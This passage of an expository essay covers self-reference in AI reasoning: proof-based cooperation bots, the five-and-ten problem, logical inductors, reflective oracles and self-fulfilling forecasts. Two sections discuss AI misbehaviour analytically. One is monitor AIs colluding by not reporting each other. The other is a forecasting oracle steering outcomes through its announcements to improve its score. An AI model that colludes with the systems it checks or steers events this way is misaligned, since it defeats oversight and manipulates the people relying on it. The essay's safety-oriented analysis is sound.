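As with the copying variant, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent here. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate, because each looks for a proof that the other cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also considers CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and which defects when it plays another CupodBot.

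The match between FairBot and CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. In that system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. FairBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that FairBot defects. The exchange turns either proof into the other, so the two searches succeed or fail together. If they succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had a proof that it would cooperate, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

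None of these results requires self-recognition. FairBot has a self-description, because its rule checks what the opponent does against FairBot's own code. But neither Red nor Blue needs a premise that one of the two programs is the one carrying out the search, or that the two programs are alike. FairBot also doesn't use self-knowledge strategically. It follows a fixed rule, which its designer chose by comparing the results of cooperating and defecting, and it never makes that comparison itself.

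Critch describes two FairBots in separate rooms that print their moves at the same moment, so neither printout affects the other. Critch argues that one still can't defect while the other cooperates. No program can do this to FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The two moves are logically dependent even though no signal passes between the programs, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but the programs don't have to be twins.

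### Limited searches

The FairBot of Barasz and colleagues may search forever, so nobody could run it. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters and then stops. To show that two of these programs cooperate, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem requires that checking a proof inside the theory doesn't make the proof too much longer. The argument that the programs cooperate is then almost the same for every k. It gets longer only because k takes more digits to write, and the number of digits grows as the logarithm of k. Once k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and both programs find it.

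Critch's theorem doesn't specify how large k must be. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and suggests tabulating the smallest k that produces cooperation between simple programs in a weak proof system. Duclaux and colleagues have checked the cooperation result, along with the rest of their theory, in about 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months.

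Program D also has a counterpart among these provers. AntiBot, from the same work by Duclaux and colleagues, plays against itself and looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the proof's conclusion false, so in a sound system AntiBot finds none and defects. The system can prove that AntiBot defects, but only with more than k symbols, so a proof that a search has failed can be longer than any proof the search considered.

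This matters whenever one prover's move depends on another prover failing to find a proof. PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, is a stricter version of FairBot that also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. This lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everybody. To check that FairBot meets this extra condition, PrudentBot has to show that PA never proves the false statement that the program that always defects cooperates, which amounts to proving that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore does this check in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

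When a program can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, the proof it needs may be too long to find. For each number n, a strong enough consistent theory proves that it has no proof of a contradiction in n or fewer symbols. Any proof of this has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues treat it as an open question whether about n symbols are enough, and several of their matches depend on the answer. In one match, FairBot's opponent cooperates because its own search fails, but it is unknown whether FairBot can prove this within its limit of k symbols.

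A program can run its opponent's code and copy the result instead of looking for proofs. Two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Levine describes a remedy in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than relying on Löb's theorem.

### Experiments with readable strategies

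Cooperation by proof works in principle but is hard to use on arbitrary programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers verifying an adversary's program hopeless in practice. In an open 2013 tournament, entrants could submit any program, and each program received its opponent's code. The three highest-scoring programs ignored that code and played at random.

Language models are better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names had been removed, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was meaningless, so it wasn't just relying on labels.

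Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code at runtime, and between rounds the agents could revise their programs after seeing the opponent's previous version. The programs relied on reading code much less after the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved to simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves, much like tit-for-tat. In a repeated game, history can largely replace code analysis, whereas FairBot's result does not depend on history.

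Glass replaced the code with strategies written as short documents in ordinary English. A language model applied each one to decide whether to share a sum of money with another strategy or take it all. Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, won against eight others. The strategy that always shared and the one that always took finished in the last two places. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, as with the copying variant. The model acting as judge chose to share, and Glass attributes this choice to the model because Mirror's text doesn't determine it.

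Cooperation between AI systems isn't always desirable. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and if both have goals that conflict with their users', they may cooperate by not reporting each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in mutual cooperation. When they had only partial information, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information. This suggests that designers who want independent checks should limit what the systems can learn about each other.

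### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem makes FairBot cooperate, but it can also lead an agent to make an absurd choice. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* discusses an example called the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent has its own source code, and it decides by trying to prove what would follow from each choice.

Suppose the agent has a list of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets x dollars, and if it takes the $10, it gets y dollars". The agent checks them in order, stops at the first one it can prove, and takes whichever note is worth more according to that sentence. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0", and suppose P is first on the list.

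1. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
3. The agent's theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it proves P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. If its search has a limit, the same thing happens once the limit is large enough, by Critch's version of the theorem.

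People call such a proof *spurious*. It contains no error and P is true, but P gives no information about what would happen if the agent took the $10. If the correct sentence came before P on the list, the agent would take the $10, but in a more complicated problem the designer may not know which sentences the agent will prove first.

One repair has the agent begin by looking for a proof that it won't take a particular note. If it finds one, it takes that note. If the theory is sound, no such proof exists, so this check never changes what the agent does. But the theory can't prove that the check will find nothing, so it can no longer prove the first step of the argument.

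An ordinary prover doesn't need this repair. It could prove P, or prove that the agent takes the $5, and both theorems would be true. The first step of the argument holds only because the agent bases its choice on a proof about the results of its own choices. An ordinary prover prints a theorem because it has proved it, without comparing what would happen if it printed something else.

A solver becomes vulnerable if its designers have it choose answers by proving what score each answer would get. Suppose someone asks it whether 7920 is prime, and it scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it first considers the sentence "if I answer 'yes', I score 0, and if I answer 'no', I score minus 10", the same argument makes that sentence provable. The solver then answers "yes", although 7920 is even. A filter on questions wouldn't help, because the self-reference comes from the way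 the solver chooses its answer and the question doesn't refer to the solver.

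## Reasoners that assign probabilities to statements about themselves

A solver that can answer only "yes" or "no" must either give no answer about program D or give a wrong one. If the solver can answer with a probability, it can express uncertainty about a mathematical fact, including a fact about its own answers.

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about the result of a calculation one hasn't done. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of a computer whose output an onlooker can't predict. The output may depend on a coin toss that the onlooker didn't see. Or the onlooker may know that the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have done the calculation. The onlooker could work out the digit by thinking longer, but not how the coin landed. Under the laws of probability, a statement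 must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, because any statement implies every mathematical truth. So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is even. I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950.

### A probability assignment that describes itself

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no language that can express arithmetic can define truth for all of its own sentences. If it could, the fixed-point lemma would supply a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", and L would be true exactly when it was not. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász concluded that a language can contain its own probability function, although it can't contain its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes this conclusion.

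Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner assigns to the sentence φ, and suppose that the reasoner's language has a symbol for P. The *reflection condition* requires the following for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

*If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

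This small error makes the condition possible to satisfy. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, uses a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3".

1. If P(G) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that it was below 0.3. That is the same as being certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
2. If P(G) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that it was above 0.3, and therefore that G was false. P(G) would be 0.
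3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The reasoner is certain that P(G) is within 0.0001 of 0.3, but only 30% confident that it is on the low side.

Someone who could see the reasoner's exact probabilities would know that G is false. If the condition required the reasoner to be certain of this too, P(G) would have to be 0, and no consistent value would remain. A commenter on the post considered this a modest limitation, because programmers already avoid testing whether two rounded decimals are exactly equal.

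Exact knowledge of one's own certainty causes a similar problem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) examines the rule that anyone who is certain of something is also certain that they are certain of it. Suppose a reasoner has this rule as an axiom and is certain of everything its axioms prove. Let λ be equivalent to "the reasoner is not certain of λ". If the reasoner were certain of λ, the rule would make it certain that it is certain of λ, and therefore certain that λ is false. It can't be certain of both, so it is not certain of λ. But this conclusion is equivalent to λ, so the axioms have proved λ and the reasoner is certain of it, which is a contradiction. The rule might be true of some reasoner that doesn't have it as an axiom. The reflection condition avoids the contradiction because it makes a reasoner that is certain of φ certain only that P(φ) exceeds 0.999, or any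 other number below 1.

The proof that such an assignment exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and gives no method for computing the probabilities. The proof also left open whether the idea would overcome the Löbian obstacle. The condition doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem either. A reader of the post described an agent that can take $5 or choose an option that pays $10 unless a self-referential sentence is true. The sentence has probability 0.1, so the second option seems worth $9. Yet some assignments that satisfy the condition make the agent take the $5, because the agent is practically certain that it will do so and the condition hardly restricts what it expects if it does something else.

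### Why no program can compute a coherent assignment

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, investigate how complicated a probability assignment for arithmetic has to be. No formula of arithmetic can define an assignment that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, because "has probability 1" would then define truth, which Tarski showed is impossible. Formulas of arithmetic can define some assignments that meet a weaker requirement, based on what a theory can prove, but no program can compute any of them.

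A program similar to D shows why. Suppose a program could compute, to any desired precision, an assignment that gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. Let E be a program that computes the probability of "E outputs 1" to within 0.1, then outputs 0 if the result is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. E halts, so PA proves what it outputs. If E outputs 1, the sentence has probability 1 and the computed value is at least 0.9, so E would have output 0. If E outputs 0, the sentence has probability 0 and the computed value is at most 0.1, so E would have output 1. Therefore no program can compute such an assignment, however long it runs on each sentence, whereas D defeats a solver only within a time limit.

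A reasoner that runs on a computer therefore can't have fully coherent probabilities at any moment, but it can start with incoherent ones and keep improving them forever.

### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues call their reasoner a *logical inductor*. Every day it publishes new probabilities as prices on a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow prover publishes theorems, for example by listing on day n every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

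The market has *traders*, which are programs that try to profit from its mistakes. On day n, a trader has computing time polynomial in n, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It then submits a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly.

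A share in an unproved sentence has no agreed value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate a trader's net worth under every assignment of true and false to sentences that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day after risking only a limited sum. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B alone, a trader can buy ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 once the prover has published "A or B".

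The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader limited to polynomial time exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet it:

1. The program combines the possible traders into a single firm. It gives each trader a budget so that none can lose too much, and gives traders later in the list less weight.
2. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. Imagine raising the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at some prices this adjustment changes nothing. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The program tries one set of rational prices after another until it finds one that is close enough.
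3. The firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all time. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

The prices have to reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only one input at a time, by running the program. A trader can buy a share in "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 99 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat this with other inputs. The day-n price of the nth sentence must therefore approach $1, even if running the program on input n takes far longer than n days. If the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

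### A sentence about its own price

A logical inductor is a program, so PA can express statements about its prices, which are the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it learns to assign accurate probabilities to these statements. Take any sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can generate efficiently, and consider the statement that the inductor's price on day n for that day's sentence lies between a and b. If the price is inside the range by a small margin, the probability the inductor assigns to this statement on day n approaches 1. If it is outside by a small margin, the probability approaches 0. The margins can shrink to zero over time. This works because traders see both the price of a sentence and the price of the statement about it, and can profit if the two don't match.

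The margins matter for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". For each day n, the fixed-point lemma gives a sentence χₙ equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents".

| Price of χₙ on day n | χₙ | Profitable trade | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | true | buy | 60 cents |
| 49.99 cents | true | buy | 50.01 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sell | 50 cents |
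| 60 cents | false | sell | 60 cents |

If the day-n price of χₙ were 40 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for PA to settle the sentence, and repeat. Selling would be just as profitable if the price were 60 cents or more on infinitely many days. The same reasoning applies to any fixed distance from 50 cents, so the price must approach 50 cents as n increases.

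The table shows a profitable trade at every price, even 50 cents, but no permitted trader can make the profitable trade at every price. It would have to buy at any price below 50 cents, even 49.99 cents, and sell at 50 cents, and this rule is not continuous. If the market allowed such traders, no prices could satisfy the criterion. A permitted trader might buy ten shares at 40 cents and five at 45 cents, make no trade at 50 cents, and begin to sell as the price rises further.

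Each χₙ still has a definite truth value, because the price is either below 50 cents or not. As n grows, the price gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profitably guess whether it is below. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ keeps returning to about one half. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the prices approach 80 cents and the proportion keeps returning to about 80%. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can work out the day-n price exactly, and from then on the price of χₙ moves towards $1 or $0.

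The inductor does better with χₙ than the yes-or-no solver does with D, but it does so without settling whether χₙ is true. It assigns a probability near one half to a statement that is either true or false. If it had to answer "yes" whenever its price was at least 50 cents and "no" otherwise, it would be wrong every time.

### Belief in consistency

A prover that uses PA can't prove or disprove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, but a logical inductor based on PA has to assign it a probability.

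For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's day-n price for "PA proves no contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 if PA is consistent. The same holds for stronger consistent theories such as ZFC. A program that treated every theory as consistent until someone found a contradiction would do equally well on these statements. But when a program can efficiently generate a list of inconsistent theories, the inductor also learns to assign a low price to the nth theory's consistency by about day n, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is enormously long.

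The price of Con(PA) itself approaches a limit strictly between 0 and $1. If it fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. Because PA can't refute Con(PA), at least one assignment that makes it true is never ruled out, and under that assignment the trader's wealth grows without limit. A symmetric argument shows that the price can't approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the limit need not be particularly high.

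The inductor therefore becomes almost certain that no contradiction appears within any computable length, but never that none appears at all. Weaver's case of reflectively coherent trust has the same gap between every instance and the general statement. The gap also appears with programs that run forever. If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine never halts, and the inductor learns to expect that it won't halt within f(n) steps. PA can't prove that the machine never halts, so the inductor's probability that it eventually halts stays above 0.

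### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor's current price for a sentence approaches the price it currently expects to assign on a chosen later day. It therefore doesn't keep predicting that prices will be higher on average tomorrow than today, because a trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow.

A stronger theorem concerns the inductor's conditional probabilities. Roughly, even if the inductor currently finds φ unlikely, its present probability for φ, conditional on its giving φ a probability above 95% on some later day, is at least about 95%.

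An exact version of this rule would be false. Let φ be equivalent to "my price for φ next week will be below 50 cents". If next week's price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the inductor correctly gives φ a probability close to 0 on that assumption. The theorem avoids this problem by counting cases near the threshold only partially. If the inductor assumes only that next week's price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of roughly one half. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise a sentence that its later self will get wrong.

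The inductor addresses the Löbian obstacle by trusting its own later probabilities on average, with an error that shrinks over time. It doesn't become certain of "if PA proves A, then A" for every sentence A, because PA doesn't prove all of these conditionals, and the inductor's probability for a sentence that PA doesn't prove has a limit below 1. Trust on average might be enough for a machine that relies on its earlier conclusions, but it doesn't give the guarantee about each successor in a long chain that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted from proofs.

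### Where the self-description comes from

None of these theorems requires the designer to give the inductor a model of itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences could reach the inductor as bare numbers. It would receive only facts of the form "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", with no label marking which sentences concern its own prices, and would still develop accurate beliefs about all of arithmetic. PA proves facts about what programs output, and the inductor is a program, so it learns about itself in the same way it learns about other programs.

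In the terms used earlier, this is self-description. It is less clear whether it includes self-recognition, because traders can base their trades on each day's prices, and some profit from treating the listed price of χₙ as the price that χₙ refers to. Nobody has to build this connection into the market, though. The program considers every efficient trader, including those that happen to make the connection, and their profits influence the prices. A trader that exploited a pattern in a distant program's outputs would gain influence in the same way.

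When the inductor searches for prices, it calculates how the firm's orders would respond to them. It doesn't calculate whether a given price would make χₙ true, and it doesn't prefer one outcome to another, so it doesn't use its self-knowledge strategically.

### Results in the limit

All of these statements describe what happens eventually. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. Early prices can also be badly incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that on day 17 gives "A and B" a probability of 12% and B alone a probability of 1%. The usual formula for conditional probability would then give A a probability of 1,200% given B.

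No program can also calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays within a given distance of $1. If one could, we could decide whether PA proves any given sentence, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the calculated one on which the price was still too low. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price has a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough distance.

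The algorithm also takes an enormous amount of time, because it simulates more and more traders and finds its prices by trial and error. It can't focus on one question, such as a particular conjecture, because it has no way to choose what to work on next. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use, and compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but has influenced practical methods that combine many predictors. Someone who asks an isolated oracle a single question needs assurance about that answer, which a theorem about the algorithm's behavior in the limit doesn't provide.

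### Reflective oracles

Another approach gives programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that predicts them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) develops this approach for games between players who can read each other's code. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that correctly predict each other, no pair of choices is stable, because whichever player would lose would switch. An oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help, because it can't in general predict programs that consult the same oracle.

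A *reflective oracle* O answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can consult O. Given such a program M, which always outputs 0 or 1, and a number p, it follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds.

Now suppose M queries the oracle O on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the result. Let q be the probability that O returns 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than one half, M would output 1 more than half the time, so O would have to return 1 every time, making q equal to 1. If q were greater than one half, M would output 1 less than half the time, and q would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be exactly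 one half, and O and M each produce 0 and 1 with equal probability. Neither result from O is wrong, because M's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist and defined agents that use one to choose the action with the best expected result. The agents treat other players as ordinary parts of the environment. When they play each other, they always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent chooses heads half the time. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

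Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions. An agent that learns by weighing hypotheses will eventually predict well if the truth is among them, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet when the world contains the agent, because a correct hypothesis about the world must also describe the agent weighing all the hypotheses. AIXI, for example, considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. If the agent and its hypotheses can consult the same reflective oracle, the hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent. Several such agents can then predict one another consistently, without an endless regress of predictions about predictions.

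These agents give more weight to worlds with short descriptions. A world with two similar agents usually has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents tend to expect others to resemble them. They also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, such an agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The agents in the 2015 work follow causal decision theory, so they would defect. Both kinds of agent use reflective oracles, so their different choices come from how they evaluate actions.

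Unlike a logical inductor, the agents of Meulemans and colleagues use what they know about themselves to choose what to do. Their actions also affect the world they are predicting, so that world is not causally isolated from them.

No real computer contains a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can revise its guess at each answer until the guess stops changing, although nobody can generally tell when this has happened. Other reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. The paper also acknowledges that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. This is a serious gap because a game can have several equilibria, and two agents with different oracles might each expect one that the other isn't playing.

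### Estimates that remain open to revision

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a different way to reason about unproved mathematics. Their *heuristic estimator* would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and return a best guess of its value. Until an argument shows that two things are related, the estimator treats them as independent.

Mathematicians often reason like this informally. About 1/ln N of the numbers near N are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about 1/(ln N)² of the numbers near N. But every prime above 2 is odd, and n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on changes it further.

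Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggested that heuristic estimators may escape Löb's theorem, and so might be able to trust their own conclusions in a way that provers can't. One reason they might escape it is that the derivation of Löb's theorem depends on proofs staying valid whatever else one learns, whereas a new argument can overturn an estimate. This doesn't establish that an estimator could trust itself without running into some other paradox. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator that had them all. Their main open problem was whether any estimator can accept sound informal arguments and reject misleading ones.

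## Predictions that make themselves true or false

A logical inductor can't settle a sentence about its own price in advance, because the price determines whether the sentence is true. Public forecasts raise the same difficulty, which social scientists were debating before electronic computers existed. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and congest it.

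### Reaction functions

Suppose somebody announces p as the probability of an event, and let the *reaction function* f(p) be the event's actual probability once people have heard the announcement. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of f. For an eclipse, f is constant because forecasts don't affect the Moon, so the only fixed point is the probability the eclipse would have without an announcement.

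Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Announcing 0 gives the event a probability of 0.2, and announcing 1 gives it a probability of 0.7. Announcing 0.4 gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and no other value of p satisfies f(p) = p, so 0.4 is the only correct announcement.

Now suppose that closing schools would prevent an otherwise certain epidemic, and that a government closes them whenever the announced probability p of the epidemic is at least one half. No value of p is correct, because the epidemic is certain if p is below one half and impossible otherwise.

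*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig 2026) gives an example in which a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A confident answer brings in money and effort, while a bleak one drives them away. Heitzig's formula for f, which gives the chance of success after each possible announcement, has exactly three fixed points, so announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct. The fixed point at 0.8 is unstable, because announcing slightly more or slightly less makes the actual chance differ from 0.8 by more than the announcement did. If the oracle gives no answer, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success.

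### When a correct announcement exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) dates the formal reply to 1954. That year Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, proved that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the prediction and stays within fixed limits.

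For probabilities, a graph of f is enough for the proof. The graph plots the resulting probability against the announced one, with both axes running from 0 to 1. Correct announcements lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the two probabilities are equal. The graph starts at or above the diagonal on the left edge and ends at or below it on the right edge, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The graph for the epidemic never meets the diagonal because it jumps from 1 to 0 at one half.

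Under the theorem, a correct announcement exists even if a forecaster can't reach it by announcing a number, seeing how people would react, and adjusting the number repeatedly. Grunberg and Modigliani rejected the interpretation of the theorem as a claim about such corrections in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck. If f(p) = 1 − p, for example, the correct announcement is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 corrects it to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and so on forever.

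A forecaster can know that a fixed point exists without knowing where it is. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. In more complicated settings, a fixed point may not exist. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

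Critics have also attacked the continuity assumption. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the sociologist Richard Henshel thought that social reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. His claim seems too strong for large crowds. Each voter may have a sharp threshold, but if the thresholds differ, the total changes gradually. The objection is much more convincing when one official with a fixed rule controls the outcome, as in the epidemic example.

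*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise, much as a reflective oracle does. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could toss a coin and announce either 0.49 or 0.51. The epidemic then happens half the time, which matches the average forecast of 0.5. Checking only the forecasts of 0.49 would reveal that an epidemic always follows them, but the forecaster passes a test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike. Perdomo proves that, for any reaction function, a forecaster can pass a chosen collection of tests to within a small error. The forecaster doesn't need to know the function in advance, because it can learn from the outcomes of earlier forecasts.

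### Influence through readers and influence through logic

In all these examples, the forecast affects the outcome because people read it and act on it. Causal isolation rules out this kind of influence. If the question is whether 7919 is prime, f(p) = 1 for every p, whatever people do after reading the answer.

An answer can also affect whether it is true even when nobody reads it, because the question can refer to the answer. Suppose program S contains a copy of the solver and a routine that computes the startup's reaction function f. S runs the copy for its full time limit on the question "What number does S output?" If the copy answers p, S outputs f(p). If the copy gives no answer, S outputs 0.4.

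The correct answers to this question are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the same three as for the founder's question. Here, though, there is no founder or investor, and S belongs to a causally isolated problem domain, like program D and its copying variant.

The founder's oracle affects its problem domain causally, while the solver asked about S is only logically related to its domain. The arithmetic of fixed points is the same in both cases, so the theorems about when correct answers exist apply to both. Several of the remedies don't apply to the solver, because they work by interfering with readers.

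### Accuracy does not settle the choice

If the founder's oracle has to be right, it can announce 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. Its record will be well calibrated whichever it chooses, but the startup will probably fail if the oracle announces 0.1 and probably succeed if it announces 0.9. An AI system that answers many questions like this could steer events considerably without ever giving a wrong answer.

Forecasters are often graded with stricter measures of accuracy called *proper scoring rules*, under which an honest probability gets the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. One of these rules uses the squared error, which for a forecast probability p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The table gives the expected squared error for some announcements about the startup, using Heitzig's formula.

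| Announced probability | Resulting chance of success | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Announcing 0 or 1 gets the best score, although both are wrong. The expected squared error is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The first term is large when the outcome is hard to predict, and the second is large when the announcement is inaccurate. Announcing 0 is slightly inaccurate but makes the outcome more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the world as it currently is.

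A forecaster can score better by steering the outcome than by announcing the correct probability, even when only one announcement is correct. If the reaction function is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is smallest at p = 0, although the only correct announcement is 0.4. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction function has a single fixed point but gives another announcement a better expected score.

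If we grade only the inaccuracy, (p − f)², then 0 and 1 lose their advantage, but the three correct answers tie at zero. The point where training began might then determine which one the oracle gives. Suppose the designers repeatedly retrain the oracle on the results of its last announcement. Starting from 0.4, its announcements fall to about 0.31, then 0.23, then 0.17, and approach 0.1. Starting from 0.85, they rise towards 0.9. The 2023 work on scoring rules found that repeated retraining, prediction markets and some other methods all lead to fixed points or close to them, so these methods make the oracle more honest but don't remove the choice between correct answers.

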